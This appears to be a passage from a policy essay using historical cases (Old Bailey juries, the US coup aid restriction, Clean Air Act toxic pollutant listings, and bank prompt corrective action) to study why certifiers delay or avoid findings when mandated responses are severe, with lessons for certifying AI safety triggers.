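In Andreoni's model, conviction becomes less likely as the penalty rises because a conscientious juror weighs the risk of convicting an innocent person against the risk of acquitting a guilty one. A harsher penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse, so the juror will want more proof. An honest certifier likewise wants more proof that an AI trigger has been met when the mandated response becomes more severe without preventing more harm.

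Earlier economic models recommended imposing the maximum fine for every offence and checking only rarely, because checks cost money and the legislature can set fines as high as it likes. That advice can backfire when juries are reluctant to convict, so Andreoni concluded that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence. Acquitting a guilty person does more harm when the crime is grave, so a juror will accept a heavier penalty for a grave crime without demanding as much extra proof.

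The Old Bailey results are better evidence that harsher penalties reduce convictions than that they weaken deterrence. Convictions for violent and sexual crimes rose by 37% after abolition. Given that increase, the death penalty had deterred less than its replacement only if offenders thought a capital conviction was less than 37% worse than the new sentence. This is implausible if everyone convicted was hanged, but far less so if most were spared, as several speakers in 1811 said condemned thieves were. For property crimes, juries mostly replaced a capital conviction with a lesser one, so the thief was still punished. Cases did not jump after the reforms, which suggests that the death penalty had added little deterrence, but court records omit crimes that nobody prosecuted.

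Parliament had already argued about this in 1811. Opponents of repeal said that if severity deterred victims from prosecuting, it should deter offenders too. Macdonald, a supporter of repeal, answered in the March debate that a thief might be in pressing need and would see an immediate gain and only a small, distant risk. In April Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, repeated the opponents' point and extended it to juries, judges and witnesses. William Wilberforce thought the uncertainty of punishment encouraged a sort of gambling.

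A demand for more proof cannot explain the banknote verdicts. Those jurors must have known that the sum was over the limit, and they gave a false answer about the facts because they objected to the sentence. Jurors could object officially by convicting and recommending mercy, and they did so more often while the death penalty was in force. But a recommendation was only advice, so jurors who wanted to be certain of saving a life had to change the finding.

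### Jurors and the certifiers of AI triggers

The closest parallel to a jury would be an outside body that tests AI models and whose findings oblige a developer to pause. Its staff, like jurors, would be told to decide only whether the trigger had occurred. The Old Bailey trials are good evidence that people given such instructions still let the required response influence their finding. If the threshold were a test score, testers could do as Rice's jury did and mark a few borderline answers down. Clear evidence would make a developer's arguments less persuasive, but it might not prevent this, since jurors undervalued banknotes without needing to be persuaded.

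Testers who had to publish their scores and reasons would find this harder than jurors did. Capp (2024), in *Children, juveniles, and crime in early modern London*, found that juries in an earlier period used defendants' age and gender to justify pious perjury. Testers would have less cause to pity a company facing a pause than jurors had to pity a defendant facing death, though they might feel for the company's staff or for patients who depended on its products. Hjalmarsson herself asks whether only a penalty as extreme as death has such an effect. The results for transportation suggest that smaller differences can matter, but they are weaker evidence.

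Jurors also had no money at stake, and those who did have something to lose could do little to influence them. London Lives' *The Criminal Trial* describes defendants who admitted guilt and pleaded hardship in the hope of a lesser conviction. A few had lawyers who directly disputed the trigger, the value of the stolen goods. In the same month as Rice's trial, a jury convicted Frederick Byrne of stealing less than £5 when he had taken a watch valued at £8. At his second trial, over a watch valued at £10, his counsel tried mainly to persuade the jury that it was worth less than £5. The Spectator reports that the jury found him guilty and that he was sentenced to death.

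The Old Bailey cases are therefore evidence of reluctance among certifiers, but little evidence of how much a wealthy defendant can achieve by lobbying them. An AI developer could spend millions of dollars on the argument that Byrne's counsel made in a few minutes. When a developer certifies its own models, as under Anthropic's policy, it acts as both defendant and jury.

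## The United States law that cuts off aid after a coup

Section 7008, a provision of the yearly United States foreign aid budget, stops aid to a government after a military coup. The State Department decides whether the provision applies. It has no deadline, so it can avoid deciding more easily than a juror at the Old Bailey, who had to return a verdict even if he objected to a death sentence. The department took 76 days to decide after a coup in Niger in 2023, and it never decided after one in Egypt in 2013.

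### What Section 7008 requires

Congress first passed the restriction in 1984 for El Salvador alone and extended it to every country a year later, according to Harrison's *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup* (2022). The law stops aid to a government if a military coup or decree has removed the country's "duly elected" leader, and it also covers coups "in which the military plays a decisive role" (Congressional Research Service, *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations*, 2025). Officials therefore have to decide what part the military played and whether the removed leader was "duly elected", a term the law does not define.

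The main loss is usually military aid. The State Department's military assistance stops, and the Pentagon's programmes to train and equip foreign forces generally stop too. The cutoff also covers economic aid to the government, but humanitarian relief, support for elections and some health and education programmes can continue. American troops may stay in the country.

The restriction is also hard to end. The State Department can lift it only by certifying to Congress that a democratically elected government has taken office. The United States imposed it on Thailand after a coup in 2014 and lifted it after elections in 2019. Sudan has been under it since 1989.

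The law sets no deadline or format for finding that a coup has occurred. Crisis Group's *Impacts of Section 7008, the ‘Coup Restriction’, on U.S. Policy in Niger* (2023) notes that the restriction legally applies as soon as the military deposes an elected leader, whatever officials call the event. In practice, aid stops only after someone concludes that the law applies, so the State Department acts as the certifier. The department has a stake in that decision because it also manages relations with the country concerned. Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, writes that officials throughout the executive branch dislike interrupting aid because they expect to lose influence.

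### Egypt in 2013

On July 3, 2013, after mass protests, the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, and suspended the constitution. A U.S. finding that this was a coup would have cut off about $1.55 billion a year in aid, including $1.3 billion for the Egyptian military, according to ABC News' *Obama Admin* (2013). Americans had interests in the aid too. Jahangiri and Aziz (2013), in *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster*, note that it was tied to Egypt's peace treaty with Israel and contributed to the budgets of defence companies such as Lockheed Martin.

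Senators from both parties called for a suspension of aid. On July 9 the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, said the administration had not determined what to call the events. According to CBS News, officials repeatedly promised to study the "complex" facts and give a verdict. On July 25 the administration indicated that it would not give one.

State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki justified the decision the next day, saying that continued aid would help Egypt make a responsible transition to democracy and that Egypt was a "stabilizing pillar" of the region. She said the law did not require a formal determination and that "it is not in our national interest to make such a determination". The New York Times' *Aid to Egypt Can Keep Flowing, Despite Overthrow, White House Decides* (2013), reposted by Coptic Solidarity, reported that avoiding a determination would let the aid continue,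 and described a legal opinion from State Department and other government lawyers as an "escape hatch". A senior official told the newspaper that the administration would not call the event a coup or anything else: "we will just not say".

Psaki's arguments about stability and democracy concern whether cutting off aid was wise, not whether the army had deposed an elected president. A Council on Foreign Relations commentator made this objection in July 2013, noting that the law has no exception for leaders who have become unpopular. The commentator disliked the law's rigidity but thought the administration should have asked Congress for a waiver.

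In October the administration withheld much of the $1.3 billion, though it still had not made a coup finding (Trager, 2013, *Obama Just Made a Terrible Mistake on Egypt*). From the 2014 budget onward, Congress made Egypt's aid available, with conditions, "notwithstanding" other provisions of law. Congress thus exempted the most expensive case from its own rule and did not insist on a finding.

### Niger in 2023

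Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on July 26, 2023, and the army joined the takeover. Niger was a close partner of the United States against jihadist groups in the Sahel. It hosted about 1,100 American troops and a drone base at Agadez that cost more than $110 million to build. France and the European Union immediately called the takeover a coup, as The Intercept's *When Is a Coup Not a Coup?* (2023) reports, but American officials avoided the word.

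In early August Secretary of State Blinken paused some aid to Niger, which he called an "interim measure" in *Foreign Assistance Programs and Events in Niger* (2023). His acting deputy, Victoria Nuland, flew to the capital and met one of the generals. She told reporters in a State Department call that she had explained what aid the United States would legally have to cut off if democracy did not return, and that "it is not our desire to go there". Later that month a Pentagon spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, was more direct about the motive. She said that the United States had "assets and interests in the region" and that a coup designation "certainly changes what we'd be able to do". Three weeks after the takeover, she was still calling it an attempted coup.

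The United States declared the ouster of Niger's president a coup on October 10. Officials told reporters that they had run out of ways to preserve constitutional order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. declares ouster of Niger’s president a coup, suspends military aid*. The soldiers who ousted him had said they were repealing the constitution and drafting another, with no firm timetable.

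By then most of the money had already stopped. The department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, said the August pause covered nearly $200 million. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a separate American aid agency, had suspended all its work in Niger in September, including a $302 million transport project. Together, these sums make up roughly all of the $500 million that Bloomberg's *US Declares Niger Uprising a Coup in Move That Will Halt Aid* reported as suspended in October. The Pentagon had halted its cooperation with Niger's forces soon after the takeover. Drone surveillance and the American military presence continued after the finding.

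The finding mainly took away the administration's power to decide when aid would resume. An administration can end its own pause whenever it likes, but it cannot end a Section 7008 restriction until an elected government takes office. American officials had also preferred to keep that power after coups in Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010, when they suspended aid as if the law applied but declined to invoke it. Anthropic was similarly willing to pause on terms it could set for itself. A response that the certifier cannot reverse is more severe than the sum of money suggests, which may explain much of the reluctance over Niger.

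### Were the costly cases slower?

The table shows the time from each coup to the finding and the aid or interest at stake. The sums are not strictly comparable because some are annual and others cover several years.

| Coup | Aid or interest at stake | Time to a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, February 2021 | A new democracy; no American bases | 1 day |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Nearly $160 million; security cooperation | 25 days |
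| Gabon, August 2023 | Maritime security in the Gulf of Guinea | 54 days |
| Niger, July 2023 | About $500 million; drone bases | 76 days |
| Egypt, July 2013 | About $1.55 billion a year; peace with Israel | Never |
| Chad, April 2021 | Stability of Chad and its neighbours | Never |
| Zimbabwe, November 2017 | Little, since other laws already barred the aid | Never |
| Sudan, October 2021 | Little, since the restriction dated from 1989 | Never |
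| Madagascar, October 2025 | About $32 million a year, mostly for health | None by mid-2026 |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for policymakers, gives the delays for Niger and Burkina Faso, and *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger’s Government a “Coup d’Etat”* (2024) gives the Burkina Faso sum. The United States took longer to make a coup finding for Niger than for Burkina Faso, where less money was at stake. It never made one for Egypt, where by far the most money was at stake. The severity argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern rests on very few cases.

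Several cases don't fit this pattern. The State Department applied the law to Thailand, even though it is a long-standing American ally. The department took twice as long to decide on Gabon as on Burkina Faso, although the United States had no obviously larger interest in Gabon. Gabon's case was legally harder, because officials could reasonably have asked whether its president was "duly elected". Officers seized power minutes after the announcement that he had won an election they called not credible, according to The Star's *US officially concludes Gabon underwent a coup, State Department says* (2023).

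Ambiguity may also explain some of the other silences. Chad's president died in battle before a military council took over, so nobody had deposed him in the usual sense. International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) records that Madagascar's army announced its takeover immediately after parliament impeached the president. The State Department urged "a peaceful solution" without calling the event a coup. Jimoh's *US Urges Madagascar to Uphold Constitutional Order* puts American aid at only about $32 million, so fear of losing it is a poor explanation for the silence, particularly since the Trump administration was already cutting foreign aid broadly.

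In Sudan, a coup finding would not have cut off any more aid, because the restriction already applied. A State Department spokesman acknowledged this in 2021 but still would not call the takeover a coup. Harrison suggests that this reluctance comes from legal caution and has little to do with the aid at stake in any one country. Lawyers tell officials not to use a legal term until they are sure it applies, partly to protect the interpretation they have built up over earlier cases. She adds that the argument over Egypt made the department warier of the word. In 2009, officials had freely called events in Honduras a coup while they were still considering whether the law applied.

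Egypt is the strongest case for the argument that a severe mandated response raises incentives to dispute the trigger, because the facts were fairly clear and officials gave the national interest as their reason for not deciding whether a coup had occurred.

### The waiver

In December 2022 Congress made the response milder. The Secretary of State may now waive the restriction for a particular programme by certifying to the appropriations committees that doing so is in the national security interest. Congress also exempted aid that supports a transition to democracy. The waiver's stated purpose was to "improve consistency and transparency", and some congressional staff told Crisis Group they hoped it would make the executive branch more forthright about coups.

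Findings did not come sooner once the waiver let officials keep the programmes they valued most. The two findings of 2023 took 76 and 54 days, compared with 25 days for Burkina Faso and one for Myanmar before the waiver. Findings should have come sooner if severity was causing the delays, but two cases are too few to show that the waiver failed. Niger was an unusually valuable partner, and without the waiver the State Department might have left its case undecided, as it had Egypt's.

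The waiver also made the law only partly less severe, because officials must justify each programme to Congress and the general restriction stays until an elected government takes office. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to give Gabon maritime security assistance. The waiver worked much as its supporters had intended in that case, because the department had found that a coup had occurred and could still keep a programme it wanted.

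Even when a waiver preserves the same aid, it has an advantage over silence about whether a coup occurred, because the government has to admit that one did and defend its exception. To use the escape clause in its earlier policy, Anthropic was expected to make a similar admission. But if waivers become routine, a finding that a coup occurred will have few consequences.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of delay argue that an early finding can make a coup harder to reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations' guide warns that it can turn an unstable attempt into a "fait accompli". In Niger, Bazoum was in detention, but neighbouring states were threatening to restore him by force. Crisis Group suggests that if he had returned to office within weeks, the State Department's lawyers could have advised that his overthrow was never final, and aid could have resumed at once. Nuland could also offer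 the soldiers a way to reverse course, which would be much harder after a finding.

The offer failed. The general she had met told the Wall Street Journal later that if losing American aid was "the price to pay for our sovereignty, then let it be". In March 2024 the junta ended military cooperation with the United States, and the two governments agreed that American forces would leave by September 15. This does not prove that waiting was a mistake, because the European Union's immediate aid cutoff and West African states' sanctions did not reverse the coup either.

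This defence is hard to distinguish from simple reluctance to accept the consequences of cutting off aid. Threatening to withdraw aid is useful only where there is a lot of aid to withdraw, so a government that was honestly preserving its leverage would also delay longest where the most aid was at stake. Egypt helps separate the two explanations. Psaki spoke of supporting a new transition to democracy and gave no sign that the administration was holding back a finding in order to restore Morsi. The administration may have wanted to influence the generals' later conduct, but that would justify delaying a finding for as long as the generals stayed in power.

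Critics reply that a rule becomes optional if the certifier can wait indefinitely. On August 30, 2023, two senior Republicans in Congress complained in *McCaul, Risch Statement on Recent Coup in Gabon* (McCaul and Risch, 2023) that the State Department had still not declared a coup in Niger and that friendly governments were unsure what it would do. Harrison thinks such hesitation damages the United States' credibility and may weaken the law as a deterrent. Officers planning a coup in a strategically important country could conclude from Egypt's case that the aid would probably continue.

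### Declining to decide

In both Egypt and Niger, the main facts were public within hours. The State Department disputed the trigger by not certifying it, so nobody needed to attack the evidence, hire rival experts or argue over a definition.

A certifier that stays silent faces little beyond some criticism, so silence can be worthwhile even when the response is fairly mild. Clear evidence is also less of an obstacle than in an ordinary dispute. The juries that valued banknotes at 39 shillings had to make a finding they knew to be false, whereas the Obama administration could keep aid flowing to Egypt without making any finding.

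A certifier can use the same tactic under rules for AI emergencies if the time limit starts only when it makes its own decision. New York's "reasonable belief" test partly closes this gap. The European Commission's power to restrict a model has no such test, so the Commission could leave a dangerous case undecided for as long as it wished.

Harrison suggests that Congress could require a formal determination after a coup, and the Congressional Research Service has asked whether the law should set a deadline or give independent third parties a role. A deadline would force officials to answer, but they could still dispute the definition. In 2009 the State Department reasoned that Honduras had suffered a coup but not a "military coup", because the courts and the legislature had taken part. Congress responded by changing the provision's heading and later adding the words about a "decisive role".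 In 2010 the department suggested that Niger's president was no longer duly elected because he had extended his own rule. Congress has not ruled out that argument, and *H.R. 8595*, a House bill for the 2027 budget, keeps the phrase "duly elected".

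## Toxic air pollutants under the US Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict deadlines for acting against a hazardous air pollutant but, like the coup law, set none for finding that a pollutant was hazardous. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for that finding and rarely made it. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (1992), by Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, counts standards for only seven substances in two decades. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and made the first response to them milder.

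### What a listing set in motion

Once EPA listed a pollutant as hazardous, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 days to make them final. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Existing plants had 90 days to comply, or up to two years with a waiver. If EPA missed a deadline, any citizen could sue. The agency could reverse a listing only by showing that the pollutant was "clearly" not hazardous, which John Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), considered practically impossible.

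EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so the Act's requirement of an ample margin of safety could mean no emissions at all. In 1979 the agency calculated that a zero limit for all carcinogenic air pollutants would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and the smelting of almost every metal.

The Senate's original bill would have banned hazardous emissions unless EPA could show that they were harmless. Because a ban was so drastic, the Senate committee defined "hazardous" narrowly and expected the section to cover "a limited number of pollutants". The final Act dropped the ban and loosened the definition, but still required emissions to be kept to a safe level. Scientists then identified dozens of possible carcinogens in the air.

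EPA listed asbestos, beryllium and mercury in March 1971, three months after the Act passed, but issued the final standards only in 1973, after an environmental group had obtained a court order. It considered banning asbestos, a known carcinogen, but limited visible emissions instead, partly because of the economic consequences of a ban. Environmental groups chose not to sue, so the response was much milder in practice than the Act seemed to require. EPA could not count on the groups not to sue the next time.

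### Vinyl chloride

EPA took almost three years to set a standard for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, after the discovery that the gas causes cancer in people. John Mendeloff's *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) quotes David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, who thought the agency did not want to "flout the literal meaning of Section 112" but did not want to close the industry either. Doniger also attributed the delay in listing the gas, from May 1974 to December 1975, to EPA's wish to avoid the deadlines that listing would trigger. The agency listed vinyl chloride and proposed a standard for it on the same day.

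The standard required the best available control technology, which EPA expected to cut emissions by 95%. The agency had estimated that uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. After a 95% cut, a complete ban would prevent at most about one more case a year. An impartial certifier could reasonably have decided that this benefit did not justify closing an industry, but the Act did not clearly allow EPA to weigh one against the other.

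The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA settled by proposing tighter limits in 1977, with zero emissions as an eventual goal. EPA left the proposal pending for more than seven years, then withdrew it in January 1985, calling some of the costs unreasonable. The Natural Resources Defense Council then sued. The federal appeals court upheld EPA's use of cost and feasibility in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986), but a larger group of its judges reheard the case and ruled against the agency in July 1987.

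Judge Robert Bork rejected both sides' readings of the Act in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). He did not believe that Congress had meant to shut down whole industries without any member mentioning it. But he found that EPA had never determined what level of vinyl chloride was safe. EPA's lawyer had told the court that the agency could set a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100, if plants could not feasibly go lower.

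The court required EPA to decide first what level was safe, based only on health, although "safe" did not have to mean free of risk. EPA could then consider cost and technology in deciding how much further to go. This separated the finding from the question of whether the response was worthwhile. But the same official took both steps, and the first required judging which risks were "acceptable", so concern about cost could still easily influence the finding.

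The ruling removed the threat of an automatic ban on carcinogens. If the severity argument is right, EPA should have regulated more of them afterwards. But the General Accounting Office (GAO) counted seven regulated pollutants in March 1987 and still seven in June 1991. This is a weak test, because standards took years to develop and Congress replaced the system three years after the ruling.

### Findings that started no clock

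In 1983, under pressure from Congress, EPA promised to decide on 20 to 25 substances by the end of 1985. According to GAO's *Status of EPA's Efforts To Regulate Chemical Substances As Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1985), EPA responded by using a "notice of intent to list", which announced that a substance was probably hazardous without listing it. An EPA official told GAO that one benefit of the notice was that it did not trigger the 180-day deadline that came with listing. The agency planned to list each substance formally only when a proposed standard was nearly ready, and it thought a standard could take two to four years.

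Between June and December 1985, EPA issued these notices for nine substances, according to a footnote in Bork's opinion. It had formally listed only eight since 1970. Under the same Act, the agency was much readier to make a finding that did not commit it to anything. The comparison is imperfect because a formal listing needed more technical and cost information, and Congress was demanding announcements. EPA was also avoiding a burden on itself as well as on industry. Some of its staff felt that it "got burned" on benzene, which it listed in 1977. It took until 1984 to issue its first final benzene standard and faced a lawsuit over the delay.

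### Did strictness cause the delay?

Mendeloff argued that overregulation can cause underregulation. If officials expect a standard to cost far more than it is worth, they may reasonably prefer to set none. A strict standard also needs more evidence to be upheld in court, so each one takes up more of the agency's time. He suggested setting more standards and making each less strict. Suppose five chemicals each kill 100 people a year. One rule that cuts exposure to a single chemical by 95% would save about 95 lives each year, while five rules that each cut exposure to one chemical by half would save about 250, probably at a lower cost per life.

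Mendeloff's best evidence that milder rules provoke fewer disputes was a single rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The agency's 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, did not require companies to do all that was technically feasible, and it was the only major health rule the agency had issued that industry did not challenge. He conceded that the empirical case for his argument was much weaker than the conceptual one.

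The legal scholar John Dwyer made a related criticism in 1990, calling such laws "more symbolic than functional". As Giovinazzo explains the criticism, Congress set the goal of an environment free of risk without explaining how to reach it. Legislators could thus take credit for strictness and leave EPA to choose between obeying the text and keeping factories open.

Graham blamed the design of the Act too, but he gave more weight to its timetable, which he called "ludicrous". EPA generally needed at least two years to propose a standard and another year to finish it, but the Act allowed one year for both. When courts enforced the deadlines, the agency moved staff from other pollutants, which delayed the standards for those.

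Scarce staff, weak data and hostile administrations could each explain the delays, even if the severity of the required standards played no part. GAO's *EPA's Progress in Regulating Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1983) cited policy shifts and uncertainty about how much scientific data EPA needed. Under Anne Gorsuch, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1983, EPA listed no pollutants, proposed no rules and issued no final rules under Section 112. But under President Carter, whom environmental groups had expected to be more helpful, it had listed three pollutants and finished no standards. Graham pointed out that five administrators with different politics had all implemented the section ineffectively, so hostility can explain only part of the record.

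Weak data is harder to treat as a separate cause, because the evidence looked insufficient partly as a result of EPA asking for more of it. EPA had listed its first three pollutants on a fairly simple judgment that they were dangerous, but it later prepared long assessments of each candidate's risks and waited for independent scientists to approve them. By June 1983 it had begun assessments for 19 of its 37 priority substances, and the scientists had given written approval to two. Graham attributed this caution partly to the consequences of listing, along with the lack of guidance from Congress and the likely opposition from industry. However, some of the candidates may not have needed regulation. Of the 23 substances under review in 1985, the agency or its staff favoured not regulating 12.

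### Congress writes the list

By the mid-1980s, environmental groups were offering to accept standards based on the best available technology if EPA listed many more substances, according to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* (1986). The 1990 amendments to the Act followed much the same pattern.

Congress named 189 pollutants in the Act, so EPA no longer had to find that each one was hazardous. The agency had to limit emissions from large plants to levels no higher than the best-performing 12% of similar plants already achieved, or the best five in a small industry. Meeting such a limit can be expensive, but it is possible because some plants already do. Within eight years of setting each limit, EPA had to review the remaining health risk and tighten the limit if that risk was unacceptable.

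Standards then came much faster. GAO's *EPA's Efforts to Issue Air Toxic Standards* (1995) reported that EPA had issued 26 of the first 45. By 2022 it had set them for almost all of the 169 types of industrial source that needed them. But many were late. *Air Pollution* (2000) found that EPA had missed 198 of the 247 deadlines that had passed under the 1990 amendments as a whole.

The milder first step and the removal of EPA's choice took effect together, so the faster pace does not show which mattered more. Earlier, in 1977, Congress ordered EPA to decide within a year or two whether arsenic, cadmium, radioactive pollutants and polycyclic organic matter were hazardous, but left the strict safety standard in place. EPA listed and regulated none of the four on time. This suggests that forcing a decision was not enough while the response remained severe, though EPA could still decide against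 listing a pollutant, an option it no longer had after 1990.

From 1976, EPA interpreted the Act as allowing standards based on available technology, which made the response milder, but the agency could still choose whether to list a pollutant. This did not lead to a wave of listings, although until 1987 EPA had to worry that a court would reject its interpretation. The two changes, a fixed list and a milder duty, may have worked only in combination. A fixed list with a duty to eliminate all risk could have threatened dozens of industries at once, while a milder duty alone would have left EPA free to keep studying pollutants instead of listing them.

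A list written by the legislature prevents disputes over certification, but it is slow to correct. Graham opposed the idea before Congress adopted it, arguing that priorities should change with the science and that members of Congress lacked the time and expertise to revise them. EPA had concluded that many of its 37 priority substances no longer deserved priority. By January 2022 the official list had 188 entries, one fewer than in 1990. A mistaken entry is easier to tolerate when the first response is a filter that similar plants already use rather than a ban.

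### The later reviews

The reviews of remaining risk reopened the question Congress had put off in 1990. EPA generally treats a lifetime cancer risk of 100 in a million or more for the most exposed person as unacceptable. Between 1 and 100 in a million, it considers cost and feasibility, much as the 1987 ruling allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* (2002) predicted that the agency would miss its deadlines for these reviews and noted doubts about the data and methods.

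EPA had completed risk reviews for 101 of 119 types of source by November 2021, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). The agency had finished 55 of them since 2015, all but one under a court order or legal settlement. The overdue reviews included the one for PVC production, the industry that EPA had been reluctant to close in the 1970s.

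Scarce resources explain these delays better than the old fear of a severe response does, because the milder reviews were late as well. Every eight years EPA must also check whether cheaper or better controls have become available, a review that carries no duty to make the air safe. These checks were overdue for 79 types of source, including 44 of the 50 types of smaller source that had the least demanding standards. EPA's staff blamed the volume of work, lawsuits, scarce resources and competing priorities. The budget for this work had fallen from $6.7 million in 2020 to $3.6 million in 2021.

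Disputes have also moved beyond the reviews to the standards that follow them. EPA announced in 1985 that it intended to list ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, and Congress included it in the 1990 list. EPA classified it as a carcinogen in 2016, but by 2021 had not done new risk reviews for most industries that emit it. After EPA tightened the limits, President Trump gave sterilisation plants two more years to comply (Kann, *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules*, 2025). SEJ's *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled* (2026) reports that his administration has also exempted scores of other plants from a 2024 rule on toxic emissions from chemical plants and is rewriting the rule. A company that wants to avoid these costs can now seek an exemption or a weaker rule without having to argue that the gas is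 not hazardous.

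## Graduated sanctions for weak banks and for government deficits in the European Union

In 1991, Congress gave American bank regulators a series of increasingly severe sanctions, each tied to a bank's capital ratio. European governments agreed on a similar system for their own budget deficits in the same decade. American regulators have since closed hundreds of banks. No EU government has yet paid a fine for its deficit, although the European Commission moved to fine Bulgaria in November 2026. Both systems rely on published numbers, which leave much less to argue about than words like "hazardous" or "duly elected", so vague definitions cannot be the main reason for the difference.

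### How the American ladder works

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Losses reduce this capital first. Once it is gone, further losses fall on the deposit insurance fund, which repays the customers of failed banks.

In the 1980s, regulators decided case by case what to do about a bank that was short of capital. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that the three federal agencies had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with bankers. In about half of the 72 troubled banks GAO sampled, this approach did not improve capital or correct the causes of the shortage.

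Congress then took away much of that discretion. Under *prompt corrective action*, regulators must place every insured bank in one of five categories and respond more severely the lower the category. The ratios below were current in June 2026, according to *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | Main consequences |
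|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Must file a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by forcing a share sale, a merger or a change of managers |
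| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

The first three ratios weight assets by risk, so a government bond counts for much less than a business loan. The leverage ratio treats all assets alike. Tier 1 capital and common equity are narrower kinds of capital that absorb losses more reliably. A bank that misses any one ratio drops to the lower category. The U.S. Code defines a significantly undercapitalised bank only as one "significantly below the required minimum level". However, regulators set the numbers in advance and for every bank at once.

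A bank that reports a capital ratio of 7.9% gains little by hiring lawyers to argue that it is only technically undercapitalised, no matter how severe the response is.

Regulators can also act on their own judgment. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Federal Reserve may treat a bank as if it were one category lower because the bank is unsafe or has not corrected a poor rating in an area such as management or liquidity. It cannot use this power to move a bank into the bottom category, so the 90-day limit on closure depends only on the capital figure.

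### What happened to 569 banks

The financial crisis was the ladder's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the government's list of problem banks. Owners had dissolved or merged 46 at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and the remaining 30 were open and in reasonable health.

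Congress had designed the ladder of sanctions mainly to protect the insurance fund, and by that measure it did badly. All 270 failures cost the fund money. Another 25 banks failed without passing through the lower categories, and their losses were a similar share of their assets. Regulators told GAO that the rules were not designed for such a steep downturn. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

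Those 25 banks are an imperfect comparison because they were generally larger and often failed when their cash suddenly ran out. GAO also could not observe what the 270 would have cost if regulators had been free to keep them open, as they had been in the 1980s. The regulators said the graduated sanctions had made closures more orderly and pushed banks to raise capital earlier. An evaluation by the agencies' inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately. It attributed the problems to the rules' reliance on capital and to the speed of the decline.

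Regulators closed many banks, with 157 failing in 2010 alone, and GAO did not describe disputes over whether those banks had crossed the threshold. On that narrow point the evidence favours a fixed number and an outside certifier. But regulators had known about most of the problems long before, and more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. During that time regulators could choose whether to act, and in many cases they did nothing or waited until the last days before the bank failed or dropped into a lower category. They used their discretion much as they had before 1991, and became strict only when the threshold required them to act.

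### Losses that arrive late

A bank can't easily dispute its category, but it can influence the capital figure that determines it. Between inspections, regulators rely largely on quarterly reports that the banks fill in themselves, and a bank's capital depends on how much it expects to lose on its loans.

Suppose a bank has $85 million of capital against $1 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8.5%, and one of its borrowers is in difficulty. If the bank recognises a $10 million loss, its ratio falls to about 7.5% and it becomes undercapitalised. If it decides that the borrower will probably recover and recognises only $4 million, the ratio falls only to about 8.1% and the bank avoids that category. An honest banker could choose either figure, but one who fears being classed as undercapitalised has a reason to choose the smaller loss. Another section of the U.S. Code requires bank accounting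 to "accurately reflect the capital" of each institution and to facilitate prompt corrective action, but banks must still estimate what a doubtful loan is worth.

In one case a regulator helped a bank to change its reported capital. IndyMac, a large Californian mortgage lender, received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008. The Treasury's inspector general later found that an official at the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. IndyMac could then report that it was well capitalised and continue to take deposits through brokers without needing permission. It failed in July, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of more than $10 billion. The restriction IndyMac avoided was one of the mildest sanctions, but losing those deposits could have made the bank fail sooner, so the mild sanction was strongly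 linked to the more severe ones. The regulator, which Congress abolished in 2010, also had a financial interest because it was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised.

Silicon Valley Bank stayed in the top capital category until it failed in March 2023, without needing to alter its figures. It was the second-largest bank failure in American history up to then. Its parent company had reported a common equity ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, nearly twice the requirement. But rising interest rates had cut the market value of the bank's bonds, and accounting rules let a bank value bonds it intends to hold to maturity at what it paid for them. The unrecognised loss on those bonds alone was about $15 billion, against total equity of about $16 billion. If the bank had counted the whole loss, it would have been close to the 2% line for closure, or below it.

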